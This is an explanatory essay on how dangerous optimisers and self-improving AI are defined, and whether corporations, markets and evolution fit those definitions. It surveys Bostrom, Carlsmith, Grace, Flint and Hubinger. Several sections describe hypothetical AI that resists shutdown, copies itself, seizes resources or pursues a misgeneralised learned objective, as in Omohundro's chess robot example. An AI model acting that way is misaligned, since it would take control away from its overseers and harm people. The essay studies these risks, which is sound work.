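# Criteria for dangerous optimising and self-improving systems, and whether they apply to collectives without a unified agent

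## What is the question, and where does it come from?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of some other disaster that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can become. Many researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. Their arguments rest on a description of a very capable system that people cannot stop. It pursues an aim that conflicts with human survival, and it gains resources and capability in pursuit of that aim. In many versions, it also improves itself.

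Nothing in the description is specific to computers. A large company can do things that no single person can, it pursues profit and accumulates money and influence, and governments sometimes fail to restrain it. Markets and arms races produce results that no participant chose or can easily stop. Critics have therefore asked whether such collectives (many interacting people, organisations or AI systems, treated as one system) are already dangerous in the sense the argument requires, or whether the description is so loose that harmless things fit it. Others answer that the likeness is superficial.

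Bostrom used the word "existential" narrowly. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. By that standard, a company that sells tobacco to millions of people does great harm without posing an existential risk. An outcome could still count as existential without extinction if people survived but permanently lost control of their future.

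### The argument in its simplest form

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the argument in three steps before criticising it. First, if people build AI systems more capable than the most capable human, those systems will probably be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes they seek will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, a population of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a longer version with six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that all six would come true by 2070, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

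Both versions depend on the idea of an agent: a system that people can usefully describe as having aims and a picture of the world, and as choosing its actions by them. An aim is an outcome that the agent selects its actions to bring about. Carlsmith's model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He also counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, because it plans its moves with a model of the game. He excludes thermostats, balls rolling downhill and forest fires. The forest fire is an example that Grace often uses, since a fire brings about one type of outcome fairly reliably and so meets many proposed definitions of agency, although it plans nothing. (Optimisation, in some formal definitions, is a wider notion that requires no picture of the world.)

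An agent is misaligned if its aims, or the behaviour that results from them, are not what people intended or would want. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this definition is broad. It would include a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, even though nobody would need to worry about such a system. He suggests that the risk argument needs a much stronger notion of misalignment. For example, the agent might give far too little weight to the harm of humans losing power, or value something else so highly that it would accept that harm to get it.

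An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many different final aims. Money, computing power and continued existence are standard examples. Bostrom argued in 2012 that such things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If so, an agent with an odd aim could compete with people for the resources they are using, even if it felt no hatred towards them.

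Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that the rest of the argument for catastrophe follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument must also show that agents would pursue power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fairly describes his objection as a finding that support is missing, which is weaker than a demonstration that agents would not seek power. The objection also applies to companies. Ordinary companies plainly seek money and influence, so having an instrumental goal is not enough to make a company catastrophic.

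A self-improving system uses its present capability to raise its later capability. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, and that machine could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI system that modifies its own files and for one that builds a new successor.

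There is now some evidence for the idea. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI systems were writing more than 80% of the code it approved by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. They think automating AI research could compress years of progress into months, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They note that feedback loops are common in technology. For example, better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. AI may differ, in their view, in how much of the work of producing its successors it would do itself.

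The remaining claim is that people could not stop the system. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist cleanup. An agent with strategic awareness could foresee attempts to switch it off and act against them. Chan and colleagues add that the checks states, companies and branches of government place on one another work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest.

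### Three kinds of system

A single directed agent, such as a person or the AI system in the standard argument, has one set of aims that governs what it does. An organised group, such as a firm or a state, is made up of agents with their own aims, but it also has procedures for making decisions and people whose job is to carry them out. Whether the group is itself an agent depends on the test one applies. An undirected process, such as a market, biological evolution or an arms race, has an outcome that no participant chooses. In an arms race, each state may build weapons only because its rival does, and both may end up poorer and less safe than either wanted. On this point, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws on Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale even when everyone is free, for a time, to make non-competitive choices.

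One situation can involve all of these. A chief executive is an agent, the company is an organised group, and the market it competes in is an undirected process that may put the company at a disadvantage for doing what the chief executive would prefer.

Writers on AI risk have mostly had the single agent in mind, and they have tended to deal with groups by stipulation. Carlsmith counts nations, corporations and even parent-teacher organisations as "human" agents and sets them aside, adding that "human" need not mean innocuous. He grants that the most powerful human actors have been groups, but he treats them differently because human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not hold for a corporation with no humans in it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms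 large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, expressly to avoid drawing a precise line between individuals and collectives. Each choice suits its purpose, but neither settles whether firms and states share the properties that are supposed to make an artificial agent dangerous.

### The challenge from firms and markets

The comparison is older than the modern literature on AI risk. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), ended a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954) with a warning about handing decisions to machines. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He thought that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the parts are human.

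In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) concluded that people already share the world with artificial intelligent agents in the form of corporations. A corporation is an artificial entity that can own property, sign contracts, sue and face prosecution. That same year, other critics argued that this was a reason to worry less about future AI and more about existing organisations.

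People have since drawn three different conclusions from the likeness. One is that collectives are the danger, or at least a danger of the same sort. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Leggett's argument that corporate capitalism is already misaligned with human flourishing, because corporations enforce a single purpose and, where regulation is weak, the law can oblige them to harm human welfare if shareholders would gain. This is evidence that corporate aims conflict with human ones, but establishing an existential risk would also require showing that the harm could become both global and permanent. Kuipers did not claim that corporations pose such a risk. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and he wanted corporations to behave as responsible members of society.

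Grace concludes that the AI argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something false. She restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations are goal-directed, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they have far more power than individuals, so by the same reasoning they should be about to end human control of the future. Yet people do not generally regard corporations as an existential threat. If someone objects that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart or coherent enough, Grace answers that the original argument must include such differences so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She does not infer that AI is safe, and she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

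Her objection works only if corporations are not an existential danger. Someone who thinks collectives are the danger will deny that and consider her rewritten argument sound.

The remaining conclusion is that the comparison leaves out what matters. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes this case most fully by comparing the two property by property. Corporations are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On work that can't be divided, corporations do little better than their best member. If a company the size of Microsoft had had to play Go in 2010, it would have picked its strongest employee and lost to the world champion. Corporations also think no faster than the people in them and cannot redesign those people's brains. There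 are limits to what employees will do for a company, and it faces rivals, governments and a public that are at least as intelligent as it is.

The entry contrasts this with an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI might run much faster than a human brain, copy itself, rewrite its own algorithms and be willing to kill everyone. The entry rejects the inference that superintelligent AI must be harmless because corporations are a precedent for it. It also rejects calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

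Grace's position is closer to Arbital's than it looks, because she asks for the argument to include the differences between corporations and the paperclip-maker, and Arbital's entry lists candidates. However, the entry compares corporate behaviour that anyone can check with conjectures about the powers of a machine that nobody has built.

### Testing a definition by cases

One way to test a proposed definition of a dangerous system is to ask which familiar systems satisfy it. The definition is too broad if it includes harmless systems and too narrow if it excludes dangerous ones. We have to judge whether each system is dangerous without relying on the definition, or the test is circular. We also have to consider what the system might do under different conditions, since a system that has done no great harm so far may have been weak or well supervised.

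If a definition of dangerous systems relies on agency, it should state that requirement. Suppose a system counts as dangerous if it is better than any person at reaching its aim. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more reliably than anyone, so if getting the right product counts as its aim, the definition is too broad. One can fairly reply that a calculator has no aim, because it has no picture of the world and chooses nothing, but this reply adds a requirement of agency that the definition leaves out.

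That reply does not work for a chess program. The best programs beat every human player by searching through possible moves with a model of the game, which is close to what Carlsmith means by planning, but they are harmless. Carlsmith's remark that AlphaGo's models stop at the edge of the board also applies to chess. A chess program cannot represent being switched off, or what it could do with more computers, so it cannot plan for either. The definition therefore needs a condition on the range of things the system can take into account.

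A large hospital has that range. Its staff know about budgets, laws and politics, and together they carry out transplants that no surgeon could manage alone. Whether the hospital is better than any person at achieving an aim depends on how one words the aim. It is better at treating the sick of a whole city, but it may be no better than its best doctor at making one difficult diagnosis. The hospital also has several aims, including curing patients, training students and staying solvent, and it may have no settled ranking of them. It is a good thing to have because its main aim agrees with human survival, and the proposed definition does not require the two to conflict.

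One could repair the definition by requiring more ability. Genewein and colleagues require superhuman performance across virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. They illustrate this level with a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. No calculator, chess program or hospital comes near this. But they were defining superintelligence, and their wording would be too narrow as a definition of danger. A system that could only break into computers, or only design pathogens, might do enormous damage while being worse than people at most things.

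Carlsmith's wording is looser. He asks whether a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military or business strategy. This excludes calculators and chess programs but includes a system that specialises in hacking. It would also include many firms and states, but he had already excluded them as human. He chose a low threshold on purpose, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His argument therefore also needs conditions on planning, strategic awareness and what the system is trying to achieve.

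## When does a system count as an optimiser?

People often describe dangerous AI as "optimising" something. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), for example, describes the fear of an AI takeover partly as a fear of systems that optimise for some state of affairs in the real world, meaning that they bring it about. The word alone doesn't settle whether an optimiser has to be an agent, since people say both that a driver optimises a route and that evolution optimised the eye.

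Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, writes in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted, and that people tend to feel they know it when they see it. Alex Altair warns in *About this wiki* that most researchers would want to amend almost any statement about the field, including his own. The definitions that follow use different criteria: how unlikely the outcome was, how the system behaves when disturbed, and what happens inside it.

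### Scoring the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on optimisation. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how large any group of outcomes is. If there are finitely many, one can just count them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, compares that with the total, and takes a logarithm to base 2:

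optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a panel has ten on/off switches, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings starts a machine. If someone sets the panel and the machine starts, 1 outcome in 1,024 ranks as high as the result, so the score is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If four settings would have started the machine, the score would be log₂ (1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the result.

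Counting treats every setting as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default probability distribution, which represents what would happen if nobody acted. The score is the negative logarithm of the default probability of a result at least this good. This can change the score a great deal. If each switch had a 90% chance of being on anyway, and the machine needed all ten on, it would start about 35% of the time by default, so starting it would score only about 1.5 bits. For a company, the default might be a world without the company or the same company with average managers, and these would give different scores.

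The ranking raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky allows it to belong to an agent or to an "optimization process", so nobody needs to hold it in mind, and an observer can invent one after seeing the outcome. For example, any sequence of thirty coin tosses scores 30 bits if an observer ranks it above all others once it has come up.

He answers that one should call something an optimiser only when this shortens the description of what happens. Stating the system's aim and power must save more words than it takes, and there must be no better explanation that does without the idea of an optimiser. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Calling a strong chess program an optimiser does add something, because a weak player who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win.

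Yudkowsky acknowledges that this test depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains as machinery and would not need to call people optimisers. This makes the test awkward as a criterion for danger, because a missile is no safer when an engineer understands it completely.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much difference the optimisation made. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem in which every solution is worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach the better half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. A measure could instead use the value of each outcome rather than its rank. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring value from the worst outcome upwards, but finds that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily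 low.

One early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that wealth and power also allow people to reach goals that were unlikely in advance, so firms and states may score highly because they own a lot. Yudkowsky required more than a high score for intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An intelligent system must do well across many kinds of problem without using too many resources.

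### The bottle cap and the liver

Under a simpler definition, which doesn't rank all outcomes, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave two counterexamples. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap than without one, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan's bank balance is also much higher than it would be without his liver, since he would die without it, but it seems absurd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

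Yudkowsky's test of description rules out the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than calling it an optimiser. Filan thought the liver was harder to rule out, since it is too complicated for such a simple description.

Comparing outcomes with and without a system can also leave out real optimisers. Filan, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, borrows from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility in which a person chooses to do something that would have happened anyway. Companies can be in a similar position. A tobacco company may work hard to sell cigarettes, although a rival would sell just as many if the company closed. By this comparison, the company would not be optimising for cigarette sales.

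### Returning to a target

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of outcomes from a wider set of starting points, and returns to that course when something disturbs it. The outcomes are called the target set, and the starting points are called the basin of attraction. This definition does not separate the optimiser from the thing it works on.

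One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It minimises (x² − 2)² by repeatedly moving its estimate of x downhill. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). If the program starts at 1 and moves by 0.05 times the slope, its estimates go 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and so on towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.7 while the program is running, the next estimate is about 1.397, and the program ends up at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. But if someone changed the estimate to −1, which is outside the basin, the program would head for −1.414.

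Flint treats a team of people building a house in the same way. He imagines them in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to do the work. If someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. The target set is all the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint, and the basin is all the arrangements of healthy builders and usable materials from which they could finish the house.

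A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling. It keeps growing towards that size if someone cuts off a branch, and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down. The exact shape will differ, but every full-grown shape belongs to the target set. No particular part of the tree does the optimising.

Moving billiard balls lack this tendency. If someone shifts a ball while the others are moving, they come to rest in a different arrangement than they otherwise would have, and nothing corrects the change. A satellite moves in a more orderly way, but after a push it follows a new orbit.

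Flint describes optimising systems by three further properties:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a wall will stop it. If a robot has the job of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the wall.
- Duality is how clearly one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a tree has almost none.
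- Retargetability is how easily a small change makes the system pursue a different outcome equally well. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could send the vase to another room. No tiny change to a ball makes it roll somewhere else, and to give a tree different leaves one would have to change the genes in all of its cells.

Robustness is a matter of degree, and physics and engineering have a similar concept, resilience. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) covers measures that use a system's equations to quantify how well one of its stable patterns of behaviour survives disturbance. Someone still has to know the system well enough to choose meaningful patterns.

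According to Flint, the bottle cap does not count as an optimiser because its basin is no larger than its target set. Water inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in. He thinks the question about the liver has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The person and the surrounding economy together tend towards a higher bank balance, and the liver is one of many parts that this requires.

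This approach makes collectives easier to study, because one can ask whether a firm returns to its course after a disturbance without first finding a mind in it. But one can know the answer without knowing what one would have to switch off to stop the firm.

### Objections to the target-set definition

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and stays near after small disturbances. Attractors are common. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) applies the idea to the large-scale arrangement of galaxies, a climate in which ice covers the Earth, the fitness peaks that evolving populations climb, and the training of neural networks. A metal bar that is hot at one end also settles to an even temperature. If all these are optimising systems, meeting the definition is little evidence of danger.

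Flint partly answers the objection that physical systems that merely run down would count as optimisers. The universe tends towards disorder, but nearly all of its possible states are disordered, so the target takes up almost the whole space and this is very weak optimisation at most. The reply does not rule out the metal bar or the ball in the valley, and Flint accepts that the ball counts as an optimiser.

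In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail also counts attractors as optimisers, but it is mainly interested in a narrower class, agents. *The Road to Wanting*, from the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets a lower threshold than agency. It attributes "wantlike" behaviour to amoebas and thermostats but not to a rock rolling downhill. Other critics of Flint's definition would add learning, meaning that a dangerous agent can steer towards its aim in many environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, "optimisation risk" would include pandemics and runaway global warming. Those are real dangers, but the definition would then group together risks that call for quite different remedies.

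Flint's definition also depends on how one describes the system. Suppose a programmer adds ten on-off variables that play no part in the calculation to the square-root program, and the program sets them all to zero at every step. The program now has 1,024 times as many possible starting states, but its target is the same size. Anyone who measures strength by the relative size of the two sets will credit the program with ten extra bits, although it is no better at finding square roots.

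Whether a system counts as an optimiser also depends on the chosen target. A satellite does not return to its old orbit on its own after a push, but friction with the thin upper air slowly brings a low satellite down. If the target is "a heap of wreckage on the Earth's surface", the low satellite counts as an optimising system, because it tends towards that state even after small pushes. If the system includes the satellite's thrusters and the target is the original orbit, it also counts as an optimising system.

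Some of this trouble affects only the degree of optimisation. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) defines an attractor as requiring a basin of more than zero size, but the definition does not depend on which reasonable rule assigns sizes to sets of states. So two observers who agree about the possible states may agree that there is an attractor but disagree about how small a target it is. They also have to agree on where the system ends. An economy has no obvious boundary and no agreed list of states, so agreeing on these may be the harder part.

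Flint's definition may also be too narrow. A program could find the square root of 2 algebraically, by setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero and solving for x. It has no running estimate to disturb, and interference halfway through would probably ruin the calculation. This program solves the problem better than the other program, and the computer still passes through a series of physical states and ends with the right answer in memory. But it does not show the recovery that made the other program a good example.

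A system that only preserves things is another awkward case. Imagine a very capable AI whose only aim is to keep the pieces on a chessboard where they are for as long as possible, and which stops acting once anyone moves one. Its basin is the same as its target set, as with the bottle cap, but it might do a great deal to keep people away from the board.

Some aims have no final target. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer to go faster, and a firm that wants profit always prefers more. Dovetail's *Optimization* handles these cases better by defining an optimising system as one whose states move up a given ordering. This ordering is much like Yudkowsky's ranking, and the definition again leaves open who supplies it.

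### Searching for good options

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by what it does internally rather than by its outcomes. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective, and if it contains an explicit representation of that objective. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition because it does no searching, though it is the product of optimisation by a designer who searched for an object that would keep water in.

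Behaviour alone is a poor test of whether a system is an optimiser, because it is too easy to fit to a goal. Even a brick perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a brick. Looking at how a system works inside is meant to avoid this problem, and to separate what people train the system to do from what the system itself aims at. Engineers usually produce a neural network by running a training algorithm, which adjusts the network's many internal numbers to improve its score on some task. The training algorithm is an optimiser, but the network it produces may not be.

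Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", for a trained model that is itself an optimiser. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training might produce one because a model that has to handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by planning an answer than by memorising a good output for every situation. That could happen even when the task is only to predict the next word of a text.

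The objective a program learns can differ from the one it is trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a program to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and during training nobody could tell which. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to look for red things would go skilfully to the furniture.

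*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar structure in firms and the markets around them. Bankruptcy eventually removes firms that lose money, but it is slow and wasteful. Inside a firm, people plan much more quickly, using other measures, such as sales targets, that usually, but not always, go along with survival. We could call either survival or these measures the firm's objective, depending on whether we are asking what kept the firm alive or what its managers are trying to do.

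The definition has the advantage that one could, in principle, check it by examining the system without running it. Its main weakness is that search may not be the feature that matters. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The chess program from the previous section searches using an explicit score and is harmless. In their view, a plant does not search, and a much more powerful system that had only learned good responses might not search either.

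### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only half of optimisation, the half he calls selection. A selection process tries out options, gets a score for each and can go back to an earlier one, and only the final choice counts. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tests many candidate solutions before it returns one. He also counts natural selection, though it takes place in the world and never stops to give a final answer.

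A controller gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, senses where its target is and adjusts its fins, and each adjustment changes what it can do next. Selection has actual alternatives that can be counted, but to say that the missile hit a small target, one has to compare its single flight with others it might have taken. There is no agreed way to choose those other flights, which is the problem of the default distribution again.

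Demski ranks bottle caps, thermostats, plants, missiles and chess programs roughly from least to most agent-like. A bottle cap has no sensors and makes no corrections. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat with no written-down target. A guided missile may have a simple model of its target's movement but still steer by a fixed formula, without searching. A chess program has to control a real game, in which it can't take back a move. It does this by selection, examining many possible moves before making one.

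Demski thinks things start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program, so Hubinger's definition would exclude systems that deserve attention. A powerful controller could be badly misaligned without searching for anything. It would probably not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal, but it could still push the world steadily in a harmful direction. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system more than two kinds of system, though he says he is still somewhat confused about this.

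Both concepts are useful for describing a firm. When its managers compare five draft budgets and choose the one with the highest expected profit, they are selecting. When they run the business for the following year, reacting to strikes and price changes, they are controlling, and they never see how the other four budgets would have turned out. *Control vs Selection* applies the distinction to civilisation as a whole and suggests, only as an interesting hypothesis, that civilisation is better at control than at selection.

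### Recent formal proposals

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 formalise parts of these ideas. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a mathematical function. Its inputs are an amount of optimising power k, a target function g that gives every state of the world a value, and a starting probability for each state. Its output is a new probability for each state. When k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k increases, the expected value of g must never fall. As k grows without limit, the probability must concentrate on states whose value is close to the maximum possible, and the expected value must approach that maximum.

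One function that satisfies these conditions multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × value) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Cross and colleagues give the example of a program that sets two railway switches as two trains approach. The program assigns a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning one, 0.4 to turning the other and, because of a single error in its values, 1.0 to turning both, which makes them crash. If the four outcomes start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is about 70% with k = 10 and over 99% with k = 50.

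This definition counts the one-step solver as an optimiser, since a function that jumps straight to the best state for any k above zero qualifies. It doesn't require a target set, a picture of the world or an agent. But to apply it, somebody must already know the target function and be able to vary the power. It is useful for proving what optimisers in general would do, but not much help in finding out whether a particular system, such as the steel market, is an optimiser.

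*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) addresses which outcomes to count as possible. An AI system rarely searches everything that is possible in principle, so its developers can usually claim only that it found the best option in the region it can reach. Its performance depends on how well it searches that region and on how good the region is. The chess program searches its region extremely well, but that region contains only chess moves. A firm might search its region rather badly and still affect the world more, because its options include buying land and hiring lobbyists.

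*A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) is closer to the problem of collectives because it models a system as many interacting entities, each with its own objective. Under one condition, the system's average state does not depend on where it started, much as in Flint's definition. A whole system could therefore reliably settle into a state that is not the objective of any of its parts.

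*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) notes a conflict between defining an agent as something whose behaviour no short formula can describe and defining it as an ideal optimiser. An agent that met both definitions would have to be unpredictable while always taking the predictable, rational action. Yudkowsky's test suggests a way to reconcile them, since one can often predict a result without being able to predict the steps. None of these proposals has become the accepted definition.

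### Five systems compared

The table applies the three original definitions to five systems. "Improbable outcome" combines Yudkowsky's measure with his condition that no simpler description will do, "return to a target" is Flint's definition, and "internal search" is that of Hubinger and colleagues. Evolution is a doubtful case of internal search. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimiser that selects organisms for reproductive success, but say the comparison would not hold up under close scrutiny. Nature also contains no written score for reproductive success.

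No column requires an agent, meaning a system that has aims and represents the world. Internal search comes closest because the system must contain its objective, but a training algorithm contains its objective without representing the world. This is a good reason to distinguish optimisers from agents, as Dovetail does when it describes agents as a special and apparently more dangerous type of optimisation process.

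| System | Improbable outcome | Return to a target | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No. One can calculate a score, but gravity is a simpler explanation. | Yes, weakly. It rolls back after a push, but a wall stops it. | No. |
| Tree | Yes, if full-grown trees rank highest. Very few arrangements of the same atoms are trees. | Yes. It regrows after damage. | No. It follows inherited responses. |
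| Evolution | Yes, if reproductive success gives a consistent ranking. | Depends on the target one names. | Doubtful. It tests variants, but nothing contains the objective. |
| Market | Depends on the ranking, which an observer has to supply. | Yes where prices recover after a shock, no where the shock moves them for good. | No for the market as a whole, although traders search. |
| Firm | Yes, if profit supplies the ranking and the result beats a sensible default. | Yes, while it can replace lost staff and suppliers and carry on. | Often. Managers compare plans against a written target. |
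| Does the definition require an agent? | No. It requires a ranking and a baseline. | No. It requires a tendency and recovery. | No. It requires search and an explicit objective. |

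## Which properties are said to make an optimiser dangerous?

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature and corrects it after someone opens a window. It meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, and it is harmless. Writers on AI risk therefore add further properties, though they do not all add the same ones. Six criteria cover most of what they require:

- Broad competence beyond people's: the system outperforms the most capable people at many kinds of task, including tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and business strategy.
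- Planning with a model of the world: it chooses actions by predicting their results, and its model covers the people and institutions that could help it or stop it.
- An aim in conflict with human survival: if it achieved its aim as fully as it could, people would die out or permanently lose control of their future. The aim need not mention people at all.
- Pursuit of resources and self-preservation: it gathers things such as money, energy, computing power or influence, and acts to keep itself in existence.
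- Resistance to correction: it acts to stop people from switching it off or changing its aim.
- No rival able to stop it: people, institutions and other systems cannot hold it in check, even by working together.

A thermostat has none of these properties. Most people plan, earn money and try to stay alive, so those properties are not enough to make a system dangerous.

### Competence and planning

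Muehlhauser (2012), in a paper with Anna Salamon, adopted Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Suppose two programs each find a plan that only about one in a million alternatives would match, which is 20 bits of optimisation. If one program takes an hour and the other ten, the first achieves 20 bits an hour and the second 2. As in Yudkowsky's definition, the agent must optimise efficiently across many domains, so a thermostat has very little intelligence. The definition measures success by the agent's own preferences, which avoids using humans as the standard.

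The measure is less useful for judging danger. If a government spends a billion dollars breaking a code that a brilliant engineer could have broken for a million, it has been less efficient, but it can still read the messages. A system with huge resources can waste many of them and still achieve its goals. The definition also doesn't specify the agent's preferences, so a brilliant and kind doctor could score highly.

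Carlsmith requires less competence but more planning. A system only has to be better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, but it needs what he calls strategic awareness. This means it could answer certain questions about as well as a person, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use the answers in its plans.

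Carlsmith's idea of planning is otherwise loose. People must be able to predict the system's behaviour well by treating it as a planner, but it needs no written objective, need not plan all the time, and may consist of many interacting parts that do not plan. This could include firms, although Carlsmith sets them aside on other grounds.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid for two towns. Because of a fault in its objectives, it sends power to only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it does not threaten humanity's whole future. The system isn't trying to gain more influence or to stop its operators from removing it, so they can notice the problem and fix it.

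### How an ordinary aim could lead to conflict

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His main example is a chess-playing robot. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful enough one would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, because it can't play chess while it is off and could play better with more computers.

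Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, based a similar argument on two claims. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent system could care only about counting grains of sand. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that agents with different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals. He discussed five of these, with exceptions:

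- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more towards it if it still exists then. Software that can copy itself may not mind losing a particular copy.
- Keeping its final goals. If an agent's goals change, it will stop working towards its present ones. However, it might change them on purpose to win trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises.
- Better thinking. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, but reasoning has costs. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.
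- Better technology. This lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. Not everyone gains from a given technology, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons.
- Resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project. Even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had really made 32, if this cost it nothing that it cared about.

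Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to. On his account, an instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to pursue in its circumstances, and that reason can disappear when the circumstances change.

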